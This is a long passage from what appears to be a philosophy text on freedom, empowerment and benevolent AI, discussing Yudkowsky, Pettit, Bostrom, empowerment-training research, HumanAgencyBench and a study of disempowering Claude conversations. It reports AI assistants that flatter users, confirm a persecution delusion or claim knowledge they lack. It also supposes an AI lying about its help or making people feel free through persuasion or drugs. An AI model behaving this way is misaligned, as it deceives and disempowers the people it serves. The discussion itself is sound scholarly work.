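Some users come to regard an implant as part of themselves. In *Consent in flux*, Zhao and Lin (2026) describe a woman known as Patient R, whose implant warned her of epileptic seizures. When she had to give it up against her will, she said she had lost an irreplaceable part of herself. Zhao and Lin argue that a patient's agreement before surgery to have a device removed later may lose some of its authority once she comes to depend on the device in this way.

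Patient R may have been describing only how the loss felt. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that objects outside the body can literally be part of a person's mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga also hears about the exhibition, remembers the address and goes there.

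Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory, ready for use. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, whose notebook entry does for him what the stored memory does for Inga and explains his walk to the museum in the same way. They argue that if we would count a process as part of thinking when it happened inside the head, we should also count it when it happens outside.

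Clark and Chalmers don't count everything a person might look up as part of his mind. Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds there without checking. He also accepted the entries when he wrote them, although Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this condition was necessary. A library book that he has never opened doesn't meet most of these conditions.

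In the best-known objection, Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue that Clark and Chalmers confuse a cause of thinking with a part of it. Otto's thinking depends on his notebook, but it also depends on his glasses and the oxygen in the room, which aren't part of his mind. They add that the marks in the notebook mean something only because people have agreed on what they mean, while thoughts have meaning without any such agreement.

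The first half of this objection doesn't seem to apply to Clark and Chalmers's argument. They count the notebook as part of Otto's mind because it does the job of a memory, which oxygen doesn't do, and not because it is connected to his brain. The second half is stronger because it gives a reason to think the notebook does only part of that job. Another difference is that Inga's memories change each other without her noticing. If she learned that the museum had moved, she would expect the café inside it to have moved too, whereas Otto would have to find and correct both entries.

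For freedom as control, it hardly matters who is right. Otto gets to the museum because he chose to go, whether his notebook is a tool or part of his mind. But it does matter for sourcehood. Suppose his nephew changes the entry in the notebook, and Otto walks to 63rd Street. The nephew has deceived him if the notebook is a tool, but if it is part of Otto's mind, the nephew has directly altered one of his beliefs, much as the drug in Ruth's tea altered her desires.

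The Dutch patient's stimulator fails the tests that Otto's notebook passes, although its electrodes are in the middle of his brain. It holds no information for him to consult, and he never gets the chance to accept or reject what it does. Being inside the skull doesn't make a device part of the agent, and on this account the stimulator acts on him as a drug would. Patient R's implant is more like the notebook, since it gave her information she could use in deciding what to do.

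### Counting options

Whether augmentation adds to the agent or to her tools, it usually gives her more options. The economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu asked in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990) how we could compare the freedom that two sets of options offer. They proposed three conditions, or axioms:

1. **Indifference between no-choice situations.** If each of two sets has only one option, they offer the same freedom.
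2. **Strict monotonicity.** Two different options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. **Independence.** If we add the same new option to two sets, the comparison between them stays the same.

These three conditions each sound harmless, but if comparisons are also transitive, the only way to satisfy them all is to count the options, so the longer list always offers more freedom. Comparisons are transitive if, whenever set A offers at least as much freedom as set B, and B at least as much as set C, A also offers at least as much as C.

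Otto's ways of getting to the museum show how this happens. By the first axiom, having only a bus offers as much freedom as having only a taxi. Add walking to both, and by the third axiom {bus, walk} offers as much as {taxi, walk}. Walking alone also offers as much as a bicycle alone, so adding a taxi to both makes {taxi, walk} equal to {taxi, bicycle}. It follows that {bus, walk} equals {taxi, bicycle}, although they have no option in common. The same reasoning applies to any two pairs. By the second axiom, a pair offers more freedom than either of its members alone. Since all single options are equal, every pair offers more freedom than every single option. Repeating these steps gives the result for larger sets.

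Pattanaik and Xu saw counting as a sign that something was wrong with the axioms, and they didn't recommend it. They were most doubtful about the third axiom, independence. Suppose one person can travel only by train and another only in a blue car. Under the first axiom, they have equal freedom of choice. If we give each of them a red car as well, they are still equal under the third axiom. But the person with a train and a car surely has more choice than the person with two cars that differ in colour, because a new option adds less when it closely resembles an existing one.

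Amartya Sen objected to the first axiom because it ignores how good the options are. If we measure freedom by counting options, the Dutch patient had as much as Ruth did when she was deciding whether to take a job, since each had two. For Sen, freedom means real opportunities, so two dreadful options give less of it than two good ones. Someone who prefers counting can still insist that Ruth was only luckier, not freer.

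Even when a new option makes someone freer, it can make her worse off. Gerald Dworkin gave several reasons in *Is More Choice Better Than Less?* (1982). Comparing options takes time and effort, and it can be distressing. Having a choice also makes a person responsible for what she chooses. Once prenatal tests exist, for example, parents can no longer treat a child's inherited condition simply as something that happened. Other people may press them to take the test or blame them for refusing. Declining the test doesn't return them to the situation they were in before it was offered.

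The patients Merner and colleagues interviewed seem to have had some of these drawbacks in mind. A person who could program her own stimulator would have more options than one who couldn't, but she would also have to learn what the settings did, and she alone would be to blame if she got one wrong. This doesn't refute Pattanaik and Xu, who were measuring freedom rather than well-being, but it does mean that someone can sensibly turn down an augmentation even if it would make her freer.

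### Empowerment

Instead of counting options, we can measure how much difference they make. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, who worked on artificial agents, proposed a measure called empowerment. It is the greatest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into what it later observes:

$$\text{Empowerment} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

*A* is the agent's action and *S* is what it observes afterwards. Their mutual information, *I*(*A*;*S*), is how much you could learn about one, on average, by seeing the other. This amount depends on *p*(*a*), how often the agent takes each action, and empowerment is the highest amount that any choice of *p*(*a*) gives. If every action has one definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results that the agent can tell apart.

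A stimulator could have eight settings, four that leave the patient bedridden and four that make him manic. Another could have only four settings, but each would produce a noticeably different state.

| Device | Settings | Distinguishable results | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stimulator | 8 | 2 | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| Second stimulator | 4 | 4 | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |

The first device offers more freedom if we count settings, but the second offers twice as much if we measure empowerment, because most of the choices on the first make no difference. The first device's settings needn't be split evenly between outcomes. If seven caused mania and one left the patient in bed, the device would still provide one bit of empowerment, since whoever controlled it could choose that one setting half the time.

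Unreliable results reduce empowerment. If a device is meant to produce one of two states on command but produces the wrong one 11 per cent of the time, its empowerment is about half a bit. If it is wrong half the time, its empowerment is zero, because the result no longer depends on the command.

This is a good measure of freedom as control in the narrow sense, and it has the same weakness. Nora's lock has a million settings and two results, open and closed. Someone who knows the combination would calculate her empowerment over the door as one bit, the same as if she held the key. If we calculate it from what Nora believes before her first try, every setting has the same one-in-a-million chance of opening the door, so her empowerment is zero. The second answer seems better for deciding what she can do this afternoon.

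Empowerment also doesn't depend on what the agent wants, which is a problem for anyone who trains AI systems to empower people. Without stimulation, the patient was bedridden and could affect very little of what he would later see. With it he was manic, but he could walk around the ward, and before he entered hospital he could sign contracts with very noticeable results. By this measure, the stimulation made him freer, and his loss of judgment did not reduce that freedom.

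### The physical ceiling

Suppose an augmentation added computing power without affecting anyone's judgment. Physics would still limit how much it could add. Seth Lloyd, whose theorem about predicting decisions came up in Farid's case, calculated the limit in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). The number of logical operations a system can perform in a second depends on its energy, and can't be more than

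$$\frac{2E}{\pi\hbar}$$

where *E* is the average energy and ħ is a constant of quantum mechanics, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. By *E* = *mc*², one kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. A one-kilogram computer could therefore perform at most about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. It would have to turn its entire mass into energy for computing, so no practical machine is likely to come close. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, points out that there is a limit on memory as well.

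The number is large enough to remove some limits that looked permanent. If checking each line took only one operation, a generous assumption, Lloyd's kilogram could finish Cherniak's truth table for 138 propositions in less than a billionth of a second. But each extra proposition doubles the table, so 200 propositions would take about 94 years and 210 about 96,000 years.

So augmentation could raise this limit a long way, but it couldn't remove it. Making the computer heavier would help little. Doubling its mass would double its speed, but that would let it check only one more proposition in the same time. A computer with the mass of the Earth could check only about 82 more than a one-kilogram computer could.

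## A person looked after by a benevolent superintelligence

Better computers and implants could make people freer by making them more powerful. A benevolent superintelligence could instead leave a person's abilities as they are and act for her. It would know what she doesn't, calculate what she can't and make sure her life went well, so her own limits would do her very little harm. But if her life goes well whatever she does, how well it goes no longer depends on her. A helper with so few limits therefore puts her freedom as control at risk.

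In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky describes two ways help can go wrong. It can be so strong that a good outcome no longer depends on the person's own choices. Or people can rely on it so much that they stop trying, as some children with hundred-million-dollar trust funds do. An AI might avoid the second problem by lying about how much it would help. Yudkowsky objects that people want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do, and that a friendly AI should respect this wish.

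### A gift of $250

Suppose an AI knows Ines, who restores pianos, so well that it can predict she will earn $999,750 without help. It wants her to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives her $250, and she earns the rest as predicted. Another AI gives her $1,000,000 outright and lets her add whatever she earns.

We can call them the top-up AI and the flat-gift AI. The table shows what Ines ends up with under each policy, depending on how hard she works and assuming the top-up AI always predicts her earnings correctly.

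| Ines earns | Top-up AI gives | Her total | Flat-gift AI gives | Her total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $400,000 | $600,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,400,000 |
| $999,750 | $250 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $0 | $1,200,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,200,000 |

With the top-up AI, Ines has the same total whether she earns nothing or $999,750, while with the flat-gift AI she is a dollar richer for every dollar she earns. If she works as predicted, the flat gift is 4,000 times as large as the top-up, but it makes her total depend much more on what she does.

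Suppose she can choose to earn nothing, $250,000, $500,000 or $999,750. Empowerment measures how much her actions can influence what she later observes. Her empowerment over her total is zero bits with the top-up AI and two bits with the flat-gift AI.

Governments face the same choice when they design benefits. A benefit that falls by a dollar for every dollar someone earns works like the top-up AI. The unconditional basic income that Van Parijs defends works like the flat gift, and one commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested a basic income for that reason. Another wanted benefits to follow fixed rules, without an official deciding whether help would make him lazy.

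### Who made the money

Yudkowsky presents a dialogue between two views of the $250 gift. The proud view is that Ines made 99.975 per cent of the money herself. The uneasy view is that her effort to steer her own future was an illusion, since the AI would have given her $1,000,000 if she had done nothing.

Defenders of the proud view reply that the AI gave her $250 and left, so if she had then stopped working, she would have had only $250. They assume that the gift would have been the same had she been idle, while defenders of the uneasy view assume that the AI would have foreseen her idleness and given her more.

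Newcomb's problem involves the same disagreement. A very reliable predictor shows you two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that you would take both.

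People who favour taking both boxes argue that the million is already there or it isn't, so the second box always adds $1,000. People who favour taking only one argue that those who do nearly always leave with a million. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000. Philosophers have disagreed about the problem since Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

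The uneasy view corresponds to taking one box in Newcomb's problem. On this view, if Ines had decided differently, an accurate prediction of her decision would have been different too, so if she had decided to be idle, the gift would have been $1,000,000. The proud view corresponds to taking both boxes, because it treats the gift as settled before Ines decides.

On Yudkowsky's uneasy view, Ines's complaint is that an AI looked over her alternatives before she did and chose the outcome. She has no such complaint about determinism, because she is part of the physical world and physics can determine her future through her own decision.

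To test the uneasy view, suppose the AI waits until Ines has finished working and then makes up any shortfall. Someone who takes both boxes must now agree that her total doesn't depend on her work (up to $1,000,000), because the gift comes after her decision. It would be odd if she had much more control merely because the AI paid in January, based on a perfect forecast. If the forecast could be wrong, though, paying in advance would leave her some control, since she might surprise the AI and end up with $250.

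A commenter objected, correctly, that Ines's future still depends heavily on her. She can work and earn nearly all her money, or be idle and receive a fortune. The top-up AI has taken away only her control over how much money she ends up with. She still decides how she spends her days and whether anyone's piano gets repaired. But a superintelligence that looked after her more thoroughly might care about the pianos too, and repair any she neglected.

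### The AI's reasons

The uneasy view has a strange consequence. Suppose an AI foresees that Ines will earn $999,750 and gives her $1,000,000 because it wants her to have exactly $1,999,750. Her gift and her total are the same as with the flat-gift AI, but people who hold the uneasy view would still object. Those who hold the proud view find this alarming. A friendly AI would have to satisfy people who care about its result, its actions and the calculation that led to them.

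Those who hold the uneasy view answer that people sometimes care how they reach a goal. Ines wants to build her own career, and the AI can't do that for her. If she instead wanted cancer cured, it wouldn't matter to her whether she or the AI found the cure.

Some commenters had a simpler answer. One suggested asking what the AI would have done if the person had worked harder or less hard. Another added that the difference in outcome should be proportional to the difference in effort. An AI that wanted Ines to have exactly $1,999,750 would have given her all of it if she had been idle, so it is a top-up AI with a higher target. Its private thoughts matter to Ines only because they determine what it would have done.

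### A world with better rules

Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence could give people a world with better rules and then stop meddling. He took the idea from law, where courts follow earlier decisions partly so that people can tell what will happen if they sign a contract. Gravity is predictable too, and doesn't adapt to anyone's needs, so people learn how it works and build aeroplanes instead of praying to it. The new rules would also have to be stable, and simple enough for people to use for their own purposes.

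In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he imagines that the AI would set up these rules, fade into the background and finally vanish when nobody needed it. But he doesn't think programmers should build this preference into an AI, because it is only his own. He wants the AI to work out what humanity would want on reflection.

One commenter doubted that people as they are now could use such rules. We would want the rules to deal with accidents, injustice and the like, which are simple to name but very complicated to define in terms of physics. A rule against fatal accidents would need something that could tell a fall from a dive. Applying the rules might therefore take intelligence, in which case people would live in a world run by an alien mind. The commenter thought it might help if this mind at least seemed like a person, because human brains are good at reasoning about people.

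Yudkowsky replied that a judge's reasoning is far more complex than Maxwell's equations of electricity and magnetism, but people find judges easier to predict because they can reason in a similar way. People need to be able to understand the rules, but not the process that produces them. The commenter accepted this.

The reply shows that usable rules needn't be simple in a physicist's sense, but it doesn't show that rules can be both good and usable. Yudkowsky complained that nobody can know all the laws of a modern country, and proposed that one person should be able to read them in a month. Another commenter then offered a tax code about a page long. Others answered that defining income and charity would take many more pages, and that courts would have to settle whatever the code left out. Somebody asked whether each higher rate applied only to income above its threshold, because if it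 didn't, earning one more dollar could cost a person $2,000. A superintelligence could draft better rules, but it would still have to choose between short ones that leave hard cases open and long ones that nobody can remember.

A further problem arises if the AI can foresee how everyone will live under each possible set of rules. By choosing the rules it would also choose the lives, much as Rowe's perfect creator chooses a whole world. Ines's earnings would depend on her work under the rules it chose, but it might have chosen different rules if it had foreseen that she would be lazy. The AI could avoid this, and give Ines more control, by choosing the rules without looking at forecasts for particular people. Yudkowsky's uneasy view allows for something similar, since on that view an AI is less objectionable if it predicts the outcome in less detail.

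### The kindly master

Another commenter said he wanted fundamental choices, not just choices within a scheme an AI had dreamed up. The political philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom supports this complaint. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as non-domination. One person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices as he pleases, with nothing forcing him to respect her interests. A slave with a kindly master may do what he likes all day, but only as long as the master remains kind. On Berlin's view, people lose liberty when others interfere with them, so it is hard to explain what is wrong with the slave's position if the master never interferes.

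By Pettit's standard, the flat-gift AI is not much better than the top-up AI, because either could take away Ines's workshop at any time and she couldn't stop it. The economist Robin Hanson raised a similar worry about Yudkowsky's plans, writing that even if an AI acted from a superior kind of love, many people would object to being under its control and would see the attempt to build it as an act of war.

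Yudkowsky answered that this was like calling George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy. But Washington stopped being a possible tyrant by leaving office. An AI that set up better rules and then ceased to exist would also stop being a possible tyrant. The rules it left behind would dominate nobody, because such rules aren't agents. An AI that had only faded into the background could come back, so it would still dominate people.

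Yudkowsky also wants a strong guarantee that the AI would keep its values through a billion changes to its own code. A human master can't offer such a guarantee, since his mood may change. It would give Ines an excellent reason to feel safe, but Pettit would presumably say that it gives her no power over the AI. The philosopher Matthew Kramer, a critic of Pettit's, imagines a gentle giant who could subdue his neighbours but has no wish to, and goes off to live in a cave. Kramer thinks the giant's power doesn't make them less free, because he is so unlikely to use it.

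If Kramer is right, a sufficiently reliable guarantee would solve the problem, but if Pettit is right, people need to be able to overrule the AI. They might then overrule it by mistake and lose help they badly needed. Still, Pettit's theory seems to explain better why someone might resent an AI that she fully expected to treat her well.

### Maximising the feeling of freedom

*Freedom Is All We Need*, a post whose author says he is not a professional AI safety researcher, proposes giving every superintelligence the goal of maximising how free people feel. It defines freedom as the extent to which a person can exercise their values. The author conjectures that the feeling of freedom is a sum of all a person's values, including unconscious ones, weighted by how much each matters to them.

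Each person would have a freedom score between 0 and 1. People might rate how free they felt from 1 to 10, and divide 100 points among their values to help the AI understand what matters to them. The AI would try to increase the total of everyone's freedom scores, giving more weight to older people's scores up to a certain age. It would not be allowed to lie, interfere with the voting or use forbidden means, such as separating loved ones without their consent. It could lower one person's score only if others gained considerably more.

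The author acknowledges that an AI might find it easier to make people feel free, through persuasion, drugs or brain implants, than to make them free. The rule against lying is meant to help, because anyone could ask whether the AI had drugged them, and their score would drop if it said yes. But this protects only people who think to ask and who mind the answer.

Another problem is that an AI could raise the author's score by removing any wish that it found hard to satisfy. By his own account, being forbidden to rob his neighbour doesn't make him feel less free, because he has no wish to do it. Berlin found the same problem in his own early definition of liberty, under which a slave could become free by learning to want nothing, and he changed the definition. A high score could also be a symptom of illness, since the Dutch patient with the brain stimulator might well have given himself ten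 out of ten when he was manic and had delusions of grandeur.

Commenters also objected that one person's freedom to bring something about can conflict with another's freedom to prevent it. They added that people asked how free they feel may instead report how satisfied they are, and that somebody might want something one day and want its consequences removed the next. The author replied that the AI would find compromises and would spend less effort on people whose values kept changing. The second answer is worrying because being able to change your mind is an important part of freedom, and this AI would have a reason to neglect people who did it often.

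### What is left to do

Even if the help is honest, nobody dominates anyone, and people can still earn more by working, they may have little reason to work. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a world in which technology can do everything people now do for the sake of something else. This would affect more than paid work. People could fill their time with hobbies and family life, but many of these activities are also worthwhile partly because of their results. Ines might exercise to stay healthy, but a pill could keep her healthy instead. She might enjoy choosing furniture, but an AI that knew her taste could choose furniture she liked better.

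Bostrom thinks a good deal would remain. People could still have pleasure and rich experiences, and could do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they try to get a ball into a hole under rules that forbid carrying it there. If Ines sets out to restore a piano with her own hands, no AI can do this for her, so whether she succeeds depends on her again. Other purposes would come from other people or from tradition, as when a friend wants a song from Ines and not from a better singer.

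This restores her freedom as control over anything whose value includes her having done it, but it doesn't restore the stakes. Ines would know that if she gave up, the piano's owner could have it repaired perfectly by the evening. For some people that would spoil the work. One commenter on *Free to Optimize* said he would lose all motivation if he knew somebody had made the rules easier. But other people already put years into chess, although computers play it better than any human. People could also ask the AI to promise not to rescue them from certain failures, though it might be hard for a benevolent AI to agree if the failures were serious.

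### Assistants that try to empower people

Researchers have tried to train assistants much weaker than a superintelligence to increase what people can do. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed that an assistant should increase a person's empowerment instead of guessing her goal, since a guess is likely to be wrong when she could have many goals. They tested this in a simulation where people operated a machine remotely.

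Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied it to a language model that suggests code to programmers. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to repair the part in which the assistant guessed wrongly. The training method, called Empower, teaches the assistant to stop before it has to guess:

1. Take a finished program and cut it off at a random point.
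2. Use a language model to estimate how likely each possible length of the remaining text is.
3. Find the longest piece whose probability is still above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to suggest that piece and then stop.

Suppose the threshold is 80 per cent, and the next four words of code have probabilities of 98, 95, 90 and 60 per cent, each given the words before it. The first three together have a probability of about 84 per cent, and all four about 50 per cent, so the assistant should suggest three words and leave the fourth to the programmer, who has a real choice to make.

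Eighteen people tried this assistant and an ordinary one limited to short suggestions, without knowing which was which. They worked on a Python problem for 15 minutes with each.

| | Empower | Ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
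| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The participants also tended to find Empower's suggestions more relevant, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. In a separate test, a language model acting as the programmer solved more than twice as many problems at the first attempt with one version of the assistant as it did with the best alternative.

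The results come from competitive programming problems and from people who rejected more than nine suggestions in ten, so they can't show how people would fare with a helper whose suggestions were nearly always right. The method also depends on the assistant's ignorance, because the assistant does whatever it can predict and leaves the rest to the person. Ellis and colleagues deliberately hid the programming problem from the model that estimated the probabilities. A superintelligence might predict nearly everything Ines was going to do. By the same rule, it should then do nearly everything for her, which would make it much like the top-up AI.

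Empowerment may not be what a person wants, either. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Vivek Myers and colleagues warn that empowerment can conflict with a person's goal when pursuing that goal limits what else she can do. If Ines wanted to spend all her savings on one ruined concert grand, an assistant that maximised her empowerment would have a reason to hinder her. They also note that someone has to decide whom to empower, and that reversing a sign in the method would produce an assistant that minimised a person's empowerment.

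Empowering one person can also take power from another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) built simple simulated worlds in which a user and a bystander moved around a grid towards their own goals. They trained an assistant, which could move boxes that blocked the way, to help the user. They then checked whether the bystander had less influence over what happened than with a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. The bystander had less influence in 27 to 96 per cent of the worlds, depending on the conditions.

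The bystander's empowerment wasn't part of the assistant's goal, and neither was harming the bystander. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm, and the rate of harm varied a great deal with the assistant's goal. The bystanders were programs that never adapted to what the assistant did, and the assistant served only one user. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen with a superintelligence that tried to look after everybody, although such an AI would still have to decide what to do when two people needed the same space.

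### Testing whether chatbots leave decisions to people

Most people who use AI today use assistants that nobody has trained to increase their users' empowerment. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how far 25 such models support human agency, defined as the capacity to shape one's future willfully by acting. The benchmark covers six behaviours. For each, a language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users, and a second model scored the replies, starting from ten points and deducting some for each fault.

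| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, above money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the AI to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
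| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the AI to be a partner or a professional adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |

When asked to make a life decision, a typical model hesitated but still recommended something. On the test of this behaviour, Anthropic's models averaged 59.5 per cent and xAI's 17.8 per cent. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at leaving unusual values alone. Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5 per cent on social boundaries, while the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7 per cent.

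Sturgeon and colleagues also asked 468 people to rate 900 of the replies. The scoring model's ratings matched the human average moderately well (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement), and better than individual people's ratings matched the average of everyone else's (0.32). This makes the scoring fairly credible, but the lower figure also shows how much people disagree about what supports agency. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as a target.

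The tests cover only single replies to invented English messages, so they don't measure whether anyone gained more control over their life. They also rest on the assumption that present-day models are too unreliable to make important decisions for people in a short exchange. A superintelligence might make those decisions better than Ines would. If she should still make them herself, the reason would have to be something other than the risk of bad advice.

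### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million real conversations between people and Anthropic's model Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had other Claude models rate the conversations and summarise common patterns. On a test set, over 95 per cent of the ratings were within one severity level of a human's rating.

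They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically hers or her actions don't fit her values. Someone's real values are seldom clear from a transcript, so they mainly measured the potential for these things. The most common severe form was potential distortion of beliefs, as when Claude confirmed a user's delusion of being persecuted. It appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily.

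About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. Some users repeatedly asked what to write to a partner and seemed to send the answers unchanged. A few later expressed regret, and the summaries include the phrase "it wasn't me". Signs that users had acted against their values in this way appeared in 0.018 per cent of conversations, and signs that they had adopted distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048 per cent. Anthropic says in its summary of the research that AI's influence on personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases.

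Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Those who had adopted a distorted belief also rated the conversation better than average, while those who had acted against their values rated it worse, probably because many of them regretted what they had done. This is a serious problem for *Freedom Is All We Need*, since people can apparently be pleased with a conversation that makes their beliefs less accurate. An AI that tried to get better ratings might learn to give them more such conversations.

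Between late 2024 and late 2025, a growing share of rated conversations had the potential to disempower the user, and conditions that tend to go with it, such as user distress, also became more common. Sharma and colleagues can't tell why. The models changed, but the people who leave ratings and what they are willing to tell a chatbot may have changed too. The study covers only one company's assistant. It also looks at each conversation separately, so it could miss people who changed gradually or never came back to complain.

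Much of the harm in these conversations came from an assistant that flattered people or claimed to know things it couldn't know. A benevolent superintelligence wouldn't do that, so we can learn little from the rates about life with one. The definition of disempowerment also doesn't cover what is wrong with the top-up AI. Ines could know exactly how its policy works, hold values entirely her own and restore pianos because she loves them. She would not be disempowered in Sharma and colleagues' sense, even though nothing she earned below $1,000,000 would make her richer.

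## Two people who can lift a table only together

The AI that looked after Ines could do things for her without her help. Most human helpers have limits of their own, and often each person can do only part of the job.

Carmen wants to move a 110-kilogram oak table from the kitchen to the front room. On Saturday morning she and Idris, who lives upstairs, are standing in the kitchen. Each can raise one end of the table, but it moves only if they both lift at the same time.

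Nora could have opened her father's safe if she had known the combination. Carmen knows how to move the table but cannot do it alone, so her limit is one of power. Yet it would be odd to say that nobody in the kitchen can move the table, since she and Idris could move it together. Moving the table might belong to Carmen's decision space, to a decision space she shares with Idris, or to neither.

### Idris as part of the surroundings

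Scott Garrabrant, who described Emmy and Alexei with Abram Demski, later developed a way to draw the line between an agent and its surroundings in more than one place. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, defines a frame as three things:

$$C = (A, E, \cdot), \qquad \cdot : A \times E \to W$$

*A* is the set of ways the agent can be, and *E* is the set of ways the environment can be. The dot stands for a table that gives the resulting world, a member of *W*, for each combination of the two. If Carmen is the agent and Idris is part of her environment, the table looks like this:

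| | Idris lifts | Idris doesn't lift |
|---|---|---|
| **Carmen lifts** | Table moves | Table stays |
| **Carmen doesn't lift** | Table stays | Table stays |

An agent can ensure an outcome if at least one row contains nothing else. In symbols, where *S* is a set of worlds,

$$\text{Ensure}(C) = \{S \subseteq W \mid \exists a \in A,\ \forall e \in E,\ a \cdot e \in S\}$$

An agent can prevent an outcome if at least one row doesn't contain it. The agent controls an outcome, in Garrabrant's sense, if it can both ensure and prevent it. Carmen's bottom row contains only "table stays", so she can ensure that the table stays and prevent it from moving. No row contains only "table moves", so she can't ensure that the table moves and therefore doesn't control that outcome.

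She controls more if we describe the worlds in more detail. If we include who lifted, she controls whether she lifts. If she can also see what Idris does before she acts, she has two more options, to lift exactly when he does and to lift exactly when he doesn't. By copying him, she can ensure that nobody strains their back lifting alone. But she still can't ensure that the table moves, because seeing Idris doesn't make her strong enough to lift it by herself.

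### The pair as the agent

We can also draw the frame with Carmen and Idris together as the agent. Nothing else in the kitchen affects the result, so the environment has only one state.

| What the pair does | Result |
|---|---|
| Both lift | Table moves |
| Only Carmen lifts | Table stays |
| Only Idris lifts | Table stays |
| Neither lifts | Table stays |

The pair can ensure that the table moves and can ensure that it stays, so it controls the table completely, although neither member does.

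*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) calls the step from the pair back to Carmen "externalizing", because it moves Idris's choice into the environment. The reverse step, from Carmen to the pair, is "internalizing". Swapping the rows and columns of Carmen's table would make Idris the agent and Carmen his environment.

Redrawing the frame doesn't change how strong anyone is. A complete physical description of the kitchen would fit all these frames, so it can't tell us which one to use. As Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* points out, many frames can be put on the same set of possible worlds. The physical facts determine what goes in the cells, so no accurate frame has the table moving when Carmen lifts alone. But whoever draws the frame decides whose choices go in the rows.

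We can't always work out what people can do together from what each can do separately. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* gives the example of Jack, Kate and Luke, who vote on whether to have a party. Under one system the majority wins. Under another, a coin flip decides whether the majority wins or one of the three becomes dictator. If we record only whether the party happens, Jack and Kate each face the same three possibilities under both systems. There will be a party however they vote, there won't be one however they vote, or their own vote decides. But under majority rule Jack and Kate can ensure a party by both voting for it, while under the other system they can't, because Luke may become dictator and vote against it.

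In this framework, we assume that an agent can choose freely among its options, so the framework doesn't show that Carmen or Idris is free. We could put the weather in the rows as easily as a person. Once we assume that people can choose, the framework is useful for comparing what they can do under different descriptions.

### Meteors and promises

Being able to ensure something is a very strict test. Garrabrant considers an agent that decides whether to carry an umbrella, and adds a possible environment in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. The agent then controls nothing, not even whether it has an umbrella, because the meteor is a possibility whatever the agent chooses. The test requires something much like the total control that Fischer said responsibility doesn't require.

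Garrabrant's remedy is an operation called "assuming", which deletes some of the environment's columns. If we assume that no meteor strikes, the agent controls whether it carries an umbrella. If we assume that Idris lifts, only the left-hand column remains, and Carmen controls whether the table moves.

Ruling out a meteor seems harmless, but Idris can decide whether to make Carmen's assumption true. He might promise to lift whenever she is ready. Garrabrant and colleagues call giving up some of one's own options "committing". If Idris couldn't break his promise, he would lose his veto and Carmen would gain control of the table. Because he can break it, the promise only gives her good reason to expect his help.

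Freedom is easier to have if it means control, in the sense of counterfactual dependence. If Carmen and Idris both lift, each controls whether the table moves, because it would have stayed put if either had not lifted. But suppose neither lifts because each is waiting for the other to start. The table would still have stayed put if only one of them had lifted, so each can truthfully say that lifting would have made no difference, although together they could have moved it at any time. We have to consider both people's choices at once to see what they missed.

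### Idris as a second chooser

A game theorist would object that Idris has his own options and preferences, so he is neither part of Carmen's surroundings nor part of Carmen. The simplest way to show this is to replace each world in the table with two numbers that measure how good the result is for each person.

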